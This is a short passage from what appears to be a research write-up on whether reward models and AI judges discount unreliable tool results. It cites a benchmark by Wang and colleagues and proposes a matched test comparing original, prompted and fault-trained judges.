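These reward models had been trained on preferences between answers, not specifically to discount bad evidence. The tools that failed were also used by the agents they judged, not by the reward models themselves. A judge that rewards pointless retries in an agent might make them itself, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. Their benchmark could help check whether a judge recognises a sensible response to an error message, which is one part of discounting bad evidence.

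Much less is known about judges trained to discount bad evidence. The closest experiments are those on CSEG-RM and on the small model that Schuster and colleagues trained to resist repeated claims. Neither experiment measured how a judge responds to the same tool result at different levels of reliability.

A developer who trains a judge on injected faults should run the matched test on the original model, the original model with a weighting principle in its prompt, and the trained model. The prompted model is a demanding comparison, because a short principle moved two Qwen models by about 40 points or more without training.
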